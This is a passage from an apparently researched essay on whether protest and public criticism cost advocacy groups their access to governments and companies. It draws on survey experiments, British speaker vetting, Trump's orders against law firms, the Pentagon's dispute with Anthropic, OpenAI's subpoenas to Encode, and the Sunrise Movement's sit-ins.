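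### Groups that protest because they have lost access

The problems described so far could make campaigning look less harmful to access than it is, but reverse causation could do the opposite, because some groups may protest only after they have lost access.

In *Fight or flight*, Junk, Crepaz and Aizenberg (2026) tested whether losing access leads groups to protest. In June and July 2020 they ran an experiment within a survey of about 1,400 politically active organizations, including some large companies, in nine European countries and at EU level. Each respondent read about a then-hypothetical second wave of COVID-19. The researchers randomly varied whether the organization found it extremely hard or not particularly hard to contact politicians, and whether the government's restrictions would last two months or a year.

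Respondents then rated how likely their organization was to take certain steps, from 0 (not likely at all) to 10 (almost certain). Those who read about extreme barriers rated their organization 0.63 points more likely to put its political work on hold and 0.27 points more likely to protest, but no more likely to run media campaigns. Junk and colleagues suggest that journalists also control access, so a group that politicians will not meet may expect trouble getting into the news too.

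Both effects are small, and the effect on protest is less certain. If access made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The effect was significant only among organizations that already had little or no access during the pandemic, and it weakened when the researchers looked at smaller sets of countries. The respondents were also predicting how they would behave in an imagined situation where access was poor for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A group that a minister has deliberately shut out might be angrier or more cautious.

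The experiment therefore shows that losing access can push groups towards protest, at least in what they say they would do, but not how often this happens. Binderkrantz and Krøyer cite some similar evidence from a comparison of countries by Kriesi and colleagues (2007), who found that groups in relatively closed political systems, such as France, Italy and Spain, valued public activities more than groups in open ones, such as Britain and the Netherlands. The countries differ in many other ways, but it is implausible that demonstrations by French groups made the French political system closed.

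The length of the restrictions had about twice as large an effect on protest as being denied access. Respondents facing a year of restrictions rated protest 0.56 points higher than those facing two months. They also expected to do more media work and to put more resources into politics. Groups therefore seem more willing to protest when a policy hurts them, and the government may be losing interest in meeting them at the same time.

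### How much room is left for a penalty

The evidence against a general conflict between publicity and access is fairly strong. The Danish survey covered most of the country's national groups, its result for media work held after many adjustments, and researchers using other samples in other countries reached similar conclusions. Some officials may still punish some press campaigns, such as one that calls a minister a liar, and none of these surveys separates harsh criticism from friendly coverage. But if ordinary media work regularly reduced groups' access, the best-connected groups probably wouldn't do so much of it.

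In Denmark, disruptive protest has almost no relation with access on average, but it is hard to say which way this estimate is biased. If groups protest because they lack access, protest would tend to look more harmful than it is. It would look less harmful than it is if punished groups disappear or insecure groups never dare to protest. A group that officials could easily replace might therefore face a serious penalty for a blockade without changing the Danish figures much. The surveys also compare groups by their own tactics, so they cannot show whether an adviser would suffer for a blockade that someone else organized.

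In *Do the Privileged Benefit When Under Pressure?*, Braun and Hobma survey Dutch interest groups, partly by repeating earlier questions, to see how access varies as political conflict and polarization change. But they study the conflict around groups, and a group can be caught up in a polarized dispute without being disruptive itself. To test premise 2 properly, researchers would need to record the same groups' protests and meetings year after year, with enough disruptive groups in the sample to compare those that officials need with those they can do without.

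## Officials and companies that shut out their critics

Surveys can show which groups have access, but seldom why a particular group lost it. Occasionally an official puts the reason in writing, and in several recent cases it was criticism. These cases are the strongest evidence for premise 2, but only for the part about harsh words, because none of the people or organizations involved lost their place for blocking a door or marching on an office.

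### Britain's checks on outside speakers

In the spring of 2023, Dan Kaszeta, a chemical-weapons expert who had once worked for the White House, was due to speak at a London conference on destroying such weapons. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a public research body under the Ministry of Defence, was hosting it. About a month beforehand, an organizer emailed to cancel his invitation, explaining that staff had checked his social media and found criticism of government officials and policy. The organizer added that it was "not because we do not value your technical insight". According to the BBC's *Government to change controversial impartiality guidance on speakers*, Kaszeta had criticized Brexit and asylum policy on Twitter, subjects that have little to do with chemical weapons.

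The email is unusually good evidence because it shows that the organizer still thought Kaszeta worth hearing. In other cases, an official may drop an adviser simply because he no longer finds her useful. Kaszeta lost his access even though he kept his credibility, at least on chemical weapons.

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, had written two sets of guidance on such checks. The first, from November 2021, applied to civil servants' diversity networks. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the government said these networks should avoid speakers whose "adverse commentary" on policy or on people in government could make the civil service look partial. The second, from 2022, applied to training events for Cabinet Office staff. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office officials told to check speakers'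 social media for 'problematic' comments* reported that officials had to check up to five years of a speaker's posts. The government never published the 2022 guidance, which became known only through a leak to the press.

Kaszeta went public and hired the law firm Leigh Day to challenge the decision. The conference had already gone ahead in May when the laboratory apologized on 7 July 2023. Twelve days after the apology, the minister responsible, Jeremy Quin, withdrew both documents, according to Leigh Day's *Government axes guidance that led to defence weapons expert Daniel Kaszeta* (2023). In its letter, which Leigh Day published in part, the laboratory called the cancellation an error and blamed a "misapplication" of rules meant for Cabinet Office events. The government never conceded that the rules were unlawful. Withdrawing them ended the court case before a judge could rule, as CJR's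 *The UK government’s effort to blacklist critics* (2024) recounts.

Kate Devlin, an expert on artificial intelligence, said she lost her place at an event about women in technology because she had criticized the government's Online Safety Bill. Markson (2023), in *Cabinet Office to change guidance used to block experts critical of government*, reports that the Home Office barred a speaker who had criticized a former home secretary. Colin Talbot, a professor of government, told Markson that he knew of 11 people whom officials had banned, and that there could be hundreds more who never found out. CJR reports that education officials monitored at least nine child-development experts and challenged or withdrew their invitations to speak.

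So many cases in different departments make it unlikely that Kaszeta merely met one nervous organizer, but they don't show how often officials exclude critics. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2023 that the government did not collect figures on the speakers diversity networks invited (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Nobody knows how many critics officials vetted and still invited, or how many they never vetted.

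The checks may also have outlasted the guidance. By late December 2024 the government had not finished its review, according to Leigh Day's *Leading experts urge data watchdog to investigate “covert” and “discriminatory” checks* (2024). Seven months earlier Ruth Swailes, an education expert, had received a letter suggesting that the education department still carried out "due diligence" on speakers.

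### Executive orders against American law firms

British officials said they were protecting the civil service's impartiality, but President Trump was more open about disliking the people he excluded. In 2025 he issued executive orders against several large law firms, whose lawyers need to meet prosecutors, negotiate with agencies and enter federal courthouses. *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes one of these cases in detail.

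In his order of 25 March 2025, Trump objected to Jenner & Block's "partisan" cases and to its free legal work, which included challenges to his policies on transgender people and asylum-seekers. He also objected that the firm had employed Andrew Weissmann, who left in 2021. Weissmann had helped investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election and later criticized Trump in public. Trump told agencies to limit the firm's access to federal buildings where that access was "inconsistent with the interests of the United States", limit officials' dealings with its staff, and end government contracts that involved it.

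The Justice Department then told one of the firm's clients not to bring its Jenner lawyers to a 3 April meeting. The firm lost access in the literal sense, and it stood to lose much more because over 40% of its revenue came from government contractors, subcontractors and their affiliates.

Jenner sued three days after the order, and the court suspended the restrictions on contracts and access the same day. On 23 May the court struck down the whole order. To prove retaliation, the firm had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the government would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. A researcher would want to apply a test similar to the last one to the adviser's cancelled meeting, to find out what would have happened if the critic had kept quiet.

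Judges in three other cases reached the same result, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The government told an appeals court in March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, but then continued them, and three judges heard arguments that May.

Some firms made deals with the administration. Paul Weiss, another large firm, agreed to provide $40 million in free legal work supporting the administration's initiatives and to be politically neutral in choosing clients, and Trump revoked his order against it. Others pledged $100 million or more before they had received an order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this "something of an organic experiment, control group and all". The comparison is rough because the firms chose whether to fight or settle, but it does show that the threat of exclusion was enough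 to change what work some of them would take on.

These orders are weaker evidence of what a ministry would ordinarily do. Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, another of the cases, that no American president had ever issued orders like these against a prominent law firm. The firms had also represented people who were suing the government, so they had done more than speak. Still, the complaint about Weissmann offers some early support for premise 3, because Trump held a firm responsible for the words of a man who no longer worked there.

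### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

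In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Besides affecting the Pentagon's own purchases, the label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department.

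The Pentagon issued the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation under one of the laws in March. She wrote that the Pentagon's own records showed it had acted because of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. On 27 August she blocked it permanently, ruling that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

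The other designation went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges thought a limited financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, and the court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

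Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work even if it had never spoken to a journalist, because it refused terms the Pentagon insisted on. Customers are free to go elsewhere for that reason, and Judge Lin herself left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported in August. Criticism can plausibly explain only the rest of the punishment, above all the label that keeps other contractors away. Even that is disputed, since the appeals court found that national security was a sufficient reason for the label.

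The appeals ruling leaves open whether the criticism played a part. A gatekeeper can have a lawful reason for excluding a critic and also resent the criticism, and the Pentagon's records suggest that it resented Anthropic's. The outcome is discouraging for insiders, because a month after Anthropic won a clear ruling that officials had retaliated against it for its speech, it was still designated a supply-chain risk.

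### Companies and their critics

Evidence that companies shut out critics is thinner. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, subpoenaed documents from Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and from several other nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home while he was having dinner with his wife. Encode was then backing SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, and its staff worried that OpenAI would obtain their private conversations with legislators.

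OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the company's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and how it had become involved, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Calvin replied that Musk had nothing to do with Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

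Kwon's explanation could justify questions about Musk's money, but it is a less convincing reason to ask about a state bill, which Calvin said the subpoena also covered. Even if OpenAI meant to intimidate Encode, the subpoenas are weak evidence for premise 2 because they took away no access. Encode most needed to see state legislators, and OpenAI could not cancel those meetings. California enacted SB 53 that autumn.

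Encode also went on dealing with OpenAI. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, has said that she denounced the tactic but kept her response measured because Encode would keep meeting the company's lobbyists in state after state. The affair brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur also thinks OpenAI has since softened towards regulation, partly because of dissent among its own staff and public anger about AI. She has an interest in that view, but by her account the company did not manage to shut Encode out.

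In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained that Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). By 24 November the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

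There seem to be no reports of Anthropic cancelling a meeting, ending a collaboration or withdrawing an invitation because of the statement. This is weak evidence about whether the company will retaliate, because it covers less than three weeks. Anthropic could stop returning someone's calls without anyone else noticing, and it had good reason to avoid a public quarrel because a share sale was approaching. Many of the signers also probably had no dealings with the company to lose, and researchers who did depend on it may have decided not to sign.

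### Criticism, conflicting interests and broken confidences

A critic can lose access for reasons that have little to do with criticism. Suppose the energy ministry stops meeting the adviser a week after her charity attacks the minister in the press. If the attack quoted a confidential draft, her contact might have stopped meeting her because of the leak. If her charity was also suing the ministry over a power station, government lawyers might have advised him not to talk to her until the case ended. Premise 2 is about what happens when she leaks nothing, isn't involved in a lawsuit against the ministry, and only says in public that the minister is wrong.

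Kaszeta's case is the clearest example of exclusion for criticism alone. He had leaked nothing, his only stake in the conference was speaking at it, and the remarks held against him were about other subjects. The law firms are a harder case, because a client may reasonably refuse to hire lawyers who are suing it. But Trump also told officials to limit their contact with the firms and made other companies disclose whether they used them. In Anthropic's case, the conflict over contract terms and the public criticism arose from the same dispute, and two courts spent several months trying to separate them. OpenAI said its subpoenas concerned a conflict of interest, not criticism, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

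In the British and American government cases, the best evidence of motive came from the people who shut the critics out. The conference organizer gave his reasons in an email, Trump listed his grievances in a signed order, and the Pentagon's records contained complaints about the press. Most officials are more careful. If the adviser's contact turns her away by citing a scheduling conflict, she has no evidence of motive to show a judge or journalist, and her case won't appear in a collection like this one.

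Documented cases therefore probably understate how often quiet exclusion happens. They also overstate how bad a typical exclusion is, because people sue and journalists write when the punishment is severe. The cases show that some officials do exclude people for public criticism, including criticism that is mild or off the subject, but not how much risk an ordinary critic runs. Survey evidence also shows that groups with good access do plenty of media work.

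### What made these critics easy to exclude

In all the government exclusions, officials had discretion with few controls on how they used it. Staff at the defence laboratory applied rules that did not cover their event. Trump let agencies bar lawyers whenever their presence conflicted with the country's interests, a standard that could mean almost anything. Paul Clement, arguing for the law firms on appeal, said the president had skipped the 13-step analysis the government normally uses for security decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

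Secrecy helped the British officials, because the public could not read the guidance they were using and most speakers could not find out why they had not been invited. There was some secrecy in the Pentagon dispute too. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until the 19th. But the American exclusions were mostly public, announced on social media and in signed orders. The difference may come from their purpose, since an official who fears embarrassment wants nobody to notice an exclusion, while one who wants to deter other critics needs them to hear about it. The adviser has more reason to fear a quiet exclusion, since few politicians would make a national example of a small charity.

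Most of the targets were also fairly easy to replace. A conference can find another speaker, a company can hire other lawyers, and the Pentagon had other AI suppliers. This fits the earlier argument that officials drop people whose help they can get elsewhere, but the cases don't test that argument strongly because none involves a critic the government could not do without. The targets may also seem easier to replace than they were, because almost any person or company looks replaceable after being replaced.

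By contrast, OpenAI could not replace Encode because it had not chosen Encode. A company that cannot stop legislators from meeting with a critic may look for another way to penalize the criticism. A group could face such penalties without losing its access to legislators.

### How critics regained access

Several of these critics got back at least part of what they had lost. Publicity and the threat of a court ruling brought Kaszeta an apology and the withdrawal of the rules. Jenner & Block won its first court order within hours of suing. Paul Weiss regained its access by making concessions, an approach that would be of little use to a group whose purpose is to criticize.

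Voters may give politicians a reason not to retaliate against critics. In *Electoral Costs of Political Retaliation*, Myers, Wander and McGrath (2024) ran an experiment and a replication on how Americans respond when an elected official uses the powers of office against a company that has criticized him. Supporters of both parties thought less of the official, and the penalty was largest when he belonged to their own party. The penalty was about as large as the advantage an official usually gets from belonging to the voter's party. Participants were reacting to a described case, however, and real officials have defended such actions as policy or security. Voters' disapproval can also protect critics only when voters can see the punishment.

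A critic who wins in court may still be shut out, because a judge can strike down an order or a label but cannot make an official want to hear from the critic. After Judge Lin's provisional ruling in March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the ban on Anthropic still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Companies have even more freedom to shut out critics, because the First Amendment restricts governments. An AI company can generally refuse to meet a critic without giving a reason, and publicity is often the critic's only remedy.

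British critics also have the right to see data held about them, and using it is cheaper than a lawsuit. When Carmel O'Hagan, an expert on language teaching, asked the education department for her data, she found that officials had compiled a spreadsheet of her Twitter interactions and had written in internal emails that she had "an axe to grind". The adviser could make the same request after her cancelled meeting. It would turn up any email her contact had written about the blockade, but not a spoken remark to a colleague.

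## The Sunrise Movement's sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office and what followed

On 13 November 2018, activists organized by the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization launched the year before, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who led the Democrats in the US House of Representatives. None of the critics in the previous cases had occupied an office. If premise 2 is right and gatekeepers withdraw access from groups that protest, Sunrise should have lost access. But eighteen months later, one of its founders was helping to write climate policy for the Democratic presidential candidate.

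### Two sit-ins in a month

The Democrats had won the House a week earlier, and Pelosi was trying to become its Speaker again. Sunrise wanted the party's House leaders to refuse donations from the fossil fuel industry. It also wanted a bill for a Green New Deal, a federal programme to speed up the move to renewable energy. Matthews (2018) reported in *51 arrested for protesting Pelosi. Here's what they want* that more than 200 people took part and the police arrested 51. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, joined the protesters but left before the arrests (Good Morning America, 2018).

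Pelosi responded the same day. In *Pelosi Statement on House Democrats’ Commitment to Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2018), she said she was "inspired" by the activists and urged the Capitol Police to let them continue. She also said she had recommended bringing back the House select committee on climate change, which Republicans had abolished in 2011.

Pelosi had promised to revive the committee in an interview published before the election, as the Washington Examiner's *Nancy Pelosi dreams of climate bill if Democrats take House* (2018) reported on 31 October. TIME's *What More Do We Need To Do To Win?*, a 2022 profile of Sunrise, therefore gives the sit-in too much credit when it says she agreed to the committee "on the spot". Sunrise's reply to Pelosi noted that she had suggested the committee the week before, but the activists wanted a committee with a different job.

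On 10 December Sunrise returned with more than 1,000 people, by its own count, and sat in at the offices of Pelosi, her deputy Steny Hoyer and Jim McGovern, the incoming chair of the committee that drafts the House's rules. The Capitol Police made 138 arrests, according to The Daily Beast's *Over 130 Protesters Arrested in Climate Change Demonstration on Capitol Hill*. That morning, members had also visited more than 50 congressional offices to lobby, according to Sunrise Movement's *1000+ Young People Sitting-in at Dem House Leadership Offices* (2018). Congressional offices were evidently still willing to admit Sunrise members after the November arrests, though some of the visits may have been short meetings with junior aides.

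McGovern spoke to the protesters and pledged his support. Sunrise also said that during the sit-in Pelosi's office had offered it a meeting, according to VICE News' *Pelosi offers meeting to Green New Deal activists*. If so, the protest brought an offer of access, the opposite of what premise 2 implies. But the office may have made the offer mainly to get the protesters to leave, and one meeting would not amount to regular contact.

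### The committee Sunrise demanded and the one it got

Ocasio-Cortez had turned Sunrise's demand into a draft House rule, *Draft Text for Proposed Addendum to House Rules for 116th Congress*. In January 2019, the House instead set up a much weaker body, described in LexBlog's *House Democrats Unveil the New Select Committee on the Climate Crisis* (2019).

| | Committee demanded | Committee created |
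|---|---|---|
| Main task | Write a plan for a Green New Deal by 1 January 2020 | Investigate and recommend policies |
| Draft legislation | Required by 1 March 2020 | Not allowed |
| Power to act on bills | None | None |
| Power to compel witnesses | As for a permanent committee | None |
| Members who take fossil fuel money | Barred | Allowed |

Ocasio-Cortez listed the ban on fossil fuel money among her proposal's three main elements, although it was not in the draft rule. According to Common Dreams (2019), she complained that all three had been judged "too controversial". The new committee had no power to compel witnesses, which made it even weaker than the one set up in 2007.

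Rivalry between committees explains this better than punishment for the sit-ins does. Frank Pallone, the incoming chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had said in November that he saw no need for a new panel. Representative Ro Khanna, who backed Ocasio-Cortez's version, called the dispute "a turf war" in The Intercept's *Climate Crisis Is “Existential Threat,” House Democrats Say* (2018) and blamed Pallone's worries about his own committee's territory. Pallone would have had those worries without the sit-ins.

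In the same article, Khanna's spokesperson said Pallone's staff had told Senate staff that Pallone would "not move a Khanna bill". Khanna attributed this to his support for the Green New Deal proposal. The account is second-hand, and Pallone did not respond before publication. If it is true, the penalty fell on a politician who backed the protesters' demand rather than on the protesters themselves.

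Support for the stronger committee still grew. Sunrise counted 22 Democratic backers in Congress on the day of the December sit-ins, and by the end of the month The Intercept counted 45 current and incoming members. Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Green New Deal resolution in February 2019 with more than 60 co-sponsors.

Pelosi was unimpressed by the Green New Deal, calling it "the green dream or whatever they call it" and saying it would be one of many suggestions, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Yet she had invited Ocasio-Cortez to join the select committee. Ocasio-Cortez told reporters she had declined because the panel would only investigate, according to the Associated Press (2019). She was offered the seat even though she had joined the sit-in, but a Speaker can leave out a charity more easily than a member of Congress whose vote she needs.

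Sunrise itself got little public access to the committee. The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis' *Report on the Activities of the Select Committee on Climate Crisis* (2020) names the witnesses at two years of hearings and identifies none as a representative of Sunrise. The committee did hear from other young activists. It devoted its first hearing to them and later heard from Greta Thunberg. Its witnesses also included two young people who were suing the federal government over climate change. The chair may have wanted to avoid Sunrise in particular, or Sunrise may not have wanted to appear before a committee it had called inadequate. The committee's members and staff also held more than a thousand meetings that the report does not list, so they may have heard from Sunrise in private.

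### Who put Prakash on the task force

Sunrise endorsed Bernie Sanders for president in January 2020. After he dropped out and Joe Biden became the presumptive nominee, the two campaigns set up six task forces to agree on policy. Ocasio-Cortez and former secretary of state John Kerry chaired the nine-member climate task force, which included Varshini Prakash, a Sunrise co-founder who had helped lead the campaign against Pelosi.

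Sanders probably nominated Sunrise's leader, Varshini Prakash, to Biden's climate task force, though sources differ. Fortune's *Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash* says Biden chose her. Inside Climate News' *Biden Names Ocasio-Cortez, Kerry to Lead His Climate Task Force* also says Biden added her to his team, but quotes her thanking Sanders for his endorsement. The Biden campaign's *Biden for President and Friends of Bernie Sanders Announce Leaders* (2020) lists the members without saying who nominated whom. The Sunrise Movement (2020) announced Prakash as a Sanders nominee, along with Ocasio-Cortez and the environmental justice campaigner Catherine Flowers. Gizmodo's *Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders Made a Climate Task Force* and Grist agree. Sunrise was in a position to know, and would have had every reason to publicize it if Biden had picked its leader.

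So Sanders, an ally for whom Sunrise had campaigned, almost certainly chose her, which makes the seat weaker evidence against premise 2. Biden showed tolerance by accepting an arrangement that let his rival bring in an activist who had occupied a party leader's office, but he did not have to seek her out. Fortune offers better evidence about Biden himself, reporting that he courted Sunrise once he was the front-runner and that his transition team included its leaders after the election.

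The task force met weekly by video for a couple of months and reported in July. It called for power plants free of carbon pollution by 2035 and net-zero emissions from all new buildings by 2030, according to The Hill's *Sanders-Biden climate task force calls for carbon-free power by 2035*. Biden's earlier plan had no deadline for cleaning up electricity, and he adopted the 2035 date later that month.

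Prakash told E&E News that the recommendations "move the needle a lot" (*Biden has a new climate road map. Here’s what’s missing*). She and Sanders had a reason to present the talks as a success. E&E News pointed out that two of Biden's defeated rivals, Elizabeth Warren and Jay Inslee, had already campaigned for clean electricity by 2035. Biden might have moved to that date without Prakash in the talks, although taking part gave her a chance to argue for it with people he listened to.

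### What happened to the established groups

The adviser at the energy ministry would be more interested in how the older organizations that share Sunrise's cause fared than in how Sunrise did. There is no sign that they suffered. Staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the largest American environmental groups, testified to the select committee twice. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Union of Concerned Scientists and The Nature Conservancy each had a witness too.

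These groups did not have to take sides. When Pelosi's choice to lead the select committee became known in December 2018, the Natural Resources Defense Council applauded, while Sunrise complained that the committee was weak. *Democrats duel for climate spotlight* (Sobczyk, 2019) reports that the League of Conservation Voters at first hesitated to comment on the Green New Deal, then endorsed the resolution the day it came out. Pelosi named the rest of her committee's Democrats the same day, and the big groups praised both announcements.

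Gina McCarthy, the president of the Natural Resources Defense Council, sat on the 2020 task force with Prakash. Biden then made McCarthy his national climate adviser and Kerry his climate envoy, while Prakash was still running Sunrise in 2022. McCarthy's appointment is weak evidence of the council's standing, because she had run the Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama and had led the council only since January 2020. The leaders of the Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters were not on the task force, but the Sierra Club (2020) praised the task force's plan as "the benchmark for a Biden administration".

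None of this shows that the sit-ins helped the older groups. Democrats took over the House in January 2019 and the White House two years later, and environmental groups would have expected more invitations from them in any case. That general improvement could have masked a modest penalty from the sit-ins.

Some insiders thought Sunrise was making their work harder. An environmental advocate who had worked in and out of government told TIME that the group's extremism left "a lot of moderate, thoughtful people" annoyed with environmentalists. The advocate, whom TIME did not name, gave no example of a lost meeting. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, however, credited Sunrise with bringing new energy and ambition to the cause.

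### Why Democrats had reason to listen

Sunrise had advantages that most groups that occupy offices lack, including supporters whom the Democrats needed. During the December sit-ins, Prakash warned that if the party wanted the youth vote in 2020, it had to start work on a Green New Deal in 2019. The 2020 task forces existed to bring Sanders's voters over to Biden, and they covered health care, education and other subjects as well as climate. Sanders would therefore have had climate seats to fill even without the sit-in at Pelosi's office.

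The sit-in may still have affected whom Sanders chose. Sunrise had about a dozen local chapters before the sit-in and more than 100 by the end of 2018, according to Sunrise Movement's *2018 Pelosi Sit In*. By July 2020 it had more than 380. Sanders would have had much less reason to nominate the leader of a small, little-known group.

Sunrise also had the advantage of Ocasio-Cortez's support. The group had backed her in her primary against a senior Democrat, and *More than warming. How a climate group became diverse* (Ellfeldt, 2020) describes her appearance at the sit-in as a reward for that loyalty. She attracted media coverage and then put the group's demand into a form the House could vote on. A party leader who had thrown the activists out would have been confronting her as well.

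Pelosi was also short of support that week. Several incoming Democrats had said they would not or might not back her for Speaker, and one of them, Rashida Tlaib, publicly supported the sit-in. Refusing to engage would therefore have hurt Pelosi publicly.

The sit-in still mattered despite these advantages. Elections gave Democrats a reason to listen to young climate activists, and the sit-in helped determine which activists they listened to. But a group with no ally in the legislature could not expect a similar sit-in to get Pelosi's response from a politician who did not need its supporters.

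The case is also famous because it went well. Suppose that 20 groups occupy politicians' offices and that each has an 80% chance of losing its access as a result. The chance that at least one keeps its access is still about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰), and that group is the one that magazines will profile. Sunrise's case shows that a group can protest without losing access, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often protesting groups do lose access.

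### Protest once the Democrats were in power

Protest appears to have worked less well for Sunrise after the 2020 election, as we would expect if its access depended on what the Democrats needed from it. In October 2021, with Biden's climate spending stuck in the Senate, Sunrise activists went on hunger strike. After four days without solid food, one of the strikers, Kidus Girma, was seen by worried doctors. The strike lasted about two weeks, and the White House did not respond.

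The White House's silence toward the hunger strikers does not show that it was retaliating. It may have had nothing to offer them, since the spending was stuck largely because of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia. Congress passed a climate law with $369 billion in spending in August 2022, months after TIME had described Sunrise as failing to win. It would be hasty to credit the hunger strike with the law or to blame it for the delay.

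Sunrise did strain some of its alliances. In the autumn of 2021, its Washington chapter boycotted a voting-rights rally because pro-Israel Jewish groups were taking part. Critics accused the chapter of antisemitism, and Ocasio-Cortez distanced herself. The episode shows that even a close ally's support had limits, but it is weak evidence about the effects of sit-ins because she objected to the chapter's position on an issue unrelated to climate.

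The Pelosi sit-in is a poor test of whether officials take access away from protesters, because in 2018 Sunrise was a new group with little regular access to lose. The most useful evidence from these years concerns Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate. By early 2022 Sunrise had weekly strategy calls with his office. On 14 March its New York chapter protested outside his Brooklyn home, although one of the chapter's leaders called him the most responsive politician in the Democratic leadership.

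That is much closer to the adviser's situation, since Sunrise was risking its regular calls with people who could help. TIME reported that the calls were continuing, but its profile appeared soon after the protest, too early to tell whether Schumer's staff would gradually stop making time for them. Schumer had also faced years of pressure from the left of his party, and he may have regarded street protests as part of the job.

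Sunrise never settled into a partnership with Pelosi. In 2026, days before the primary, it endorsed Saikat Chakrabarti for her San Francisco seat, according to The Intercept's *Sunrise Movement Backs Saikat Chakrabarti, Progressive Firebrand Behind the Green New Deal*. Chakrabarti had been Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff and worked with Sunrise on the Green New Deal. He had entered the race to unseat Pelosi before she announced her retirement, and she was backing one of his opponents. Sunrise had little to fear from annoying her by then because she was about to leave Congress.

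## How companies treat groups that both confront them and work with them

Unlike Pelosi, companies don't depend on protesters' votes, so if protest makes groups lose access anywhere, it should be at companies. Most of the evidence is about American environmental groups, some of which have sued, boycotted or picketed companies and have also run joint projects with them.

Kate Odziemkowska, the management scholar who assembled much of this evidence, counts a relationship as a partnership only if both sides commit resources and work together towards an outcome, so donations and logo licences don't qualify. McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund formed such a partnership in 1990, when they set up a joint task force on restaurant waste, and the company replaced its polystyrene hamburger boxes with paper packaging. Partnership is therefore a form of access that demands much more of both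 sides than an occasional meeting.

### Why a company might choose a former opponent

A company that has improved its practices may struggle to convince people that it has. It can pay a consultant to confirm the change, but critics will notice that the company paid. Approval from a group that used to campaign against the company is more convincing because it is unexpected. In her doctoral thesis, *The Allies Of Others*, Odziemkowska (2019) argues that a partnership with a habitually friendly group gives other activists very little information. When a confrontational group agrees to a partnership, other activists may infer that the group has learned something good about the company. She quotes a Coca-Cola director who told the Financial Times in 2007 that being associated with a nongovernmental organization was very powerful, "especially if it's an activist one".

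A group that works with a company may also calm the company's other critics. One executive said that if Greenpeace threatened his company while it was working with the animal rights group PETA, he would expect PETA to call Greenpeace and tell it to back off. PETA would have a reason to do so, since a scandal at the company could damage PETA's own reputation.

In the earlier model of the gatekeeper's decision, a history of conflict can therefore raise the value of what a group offers, but it can also raise the expected damage from dealing with the group.

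### Why it might refuse

A group that partners with a company usually gets to see how the company works. Odziemkowska told Rotman Insights Hub in *Friend or foe?* that companies have to open their doors and documents to organizations whose movements are quite critical of big business. The group may ask for more because of what it finds there. Activists also tend to recommend larger and costlier changes than a company's other advisers.

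The company also takes a risk by making promises to people who know how to run a campaign. Ford suffered a backlash from activists when it failed to meet its commitments. Martin Zimmerman, a former Ford vice president, later advised companies to consider, before making a promise, whether changed circumstances might prevent them from keeping it.

Groups have their own reasons to distrust companies, including worries about greenwashing, in which a company uses its association with a group to look better without changing much. One Fortune 500 executive told Odziemkowska that when the company looked for partners among groups that wanted to improve the world, "no one wanted to work with us". So if a company has no partnership with a group that has attacked it, the group may have been the one that refused.

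### What predicts a partnership

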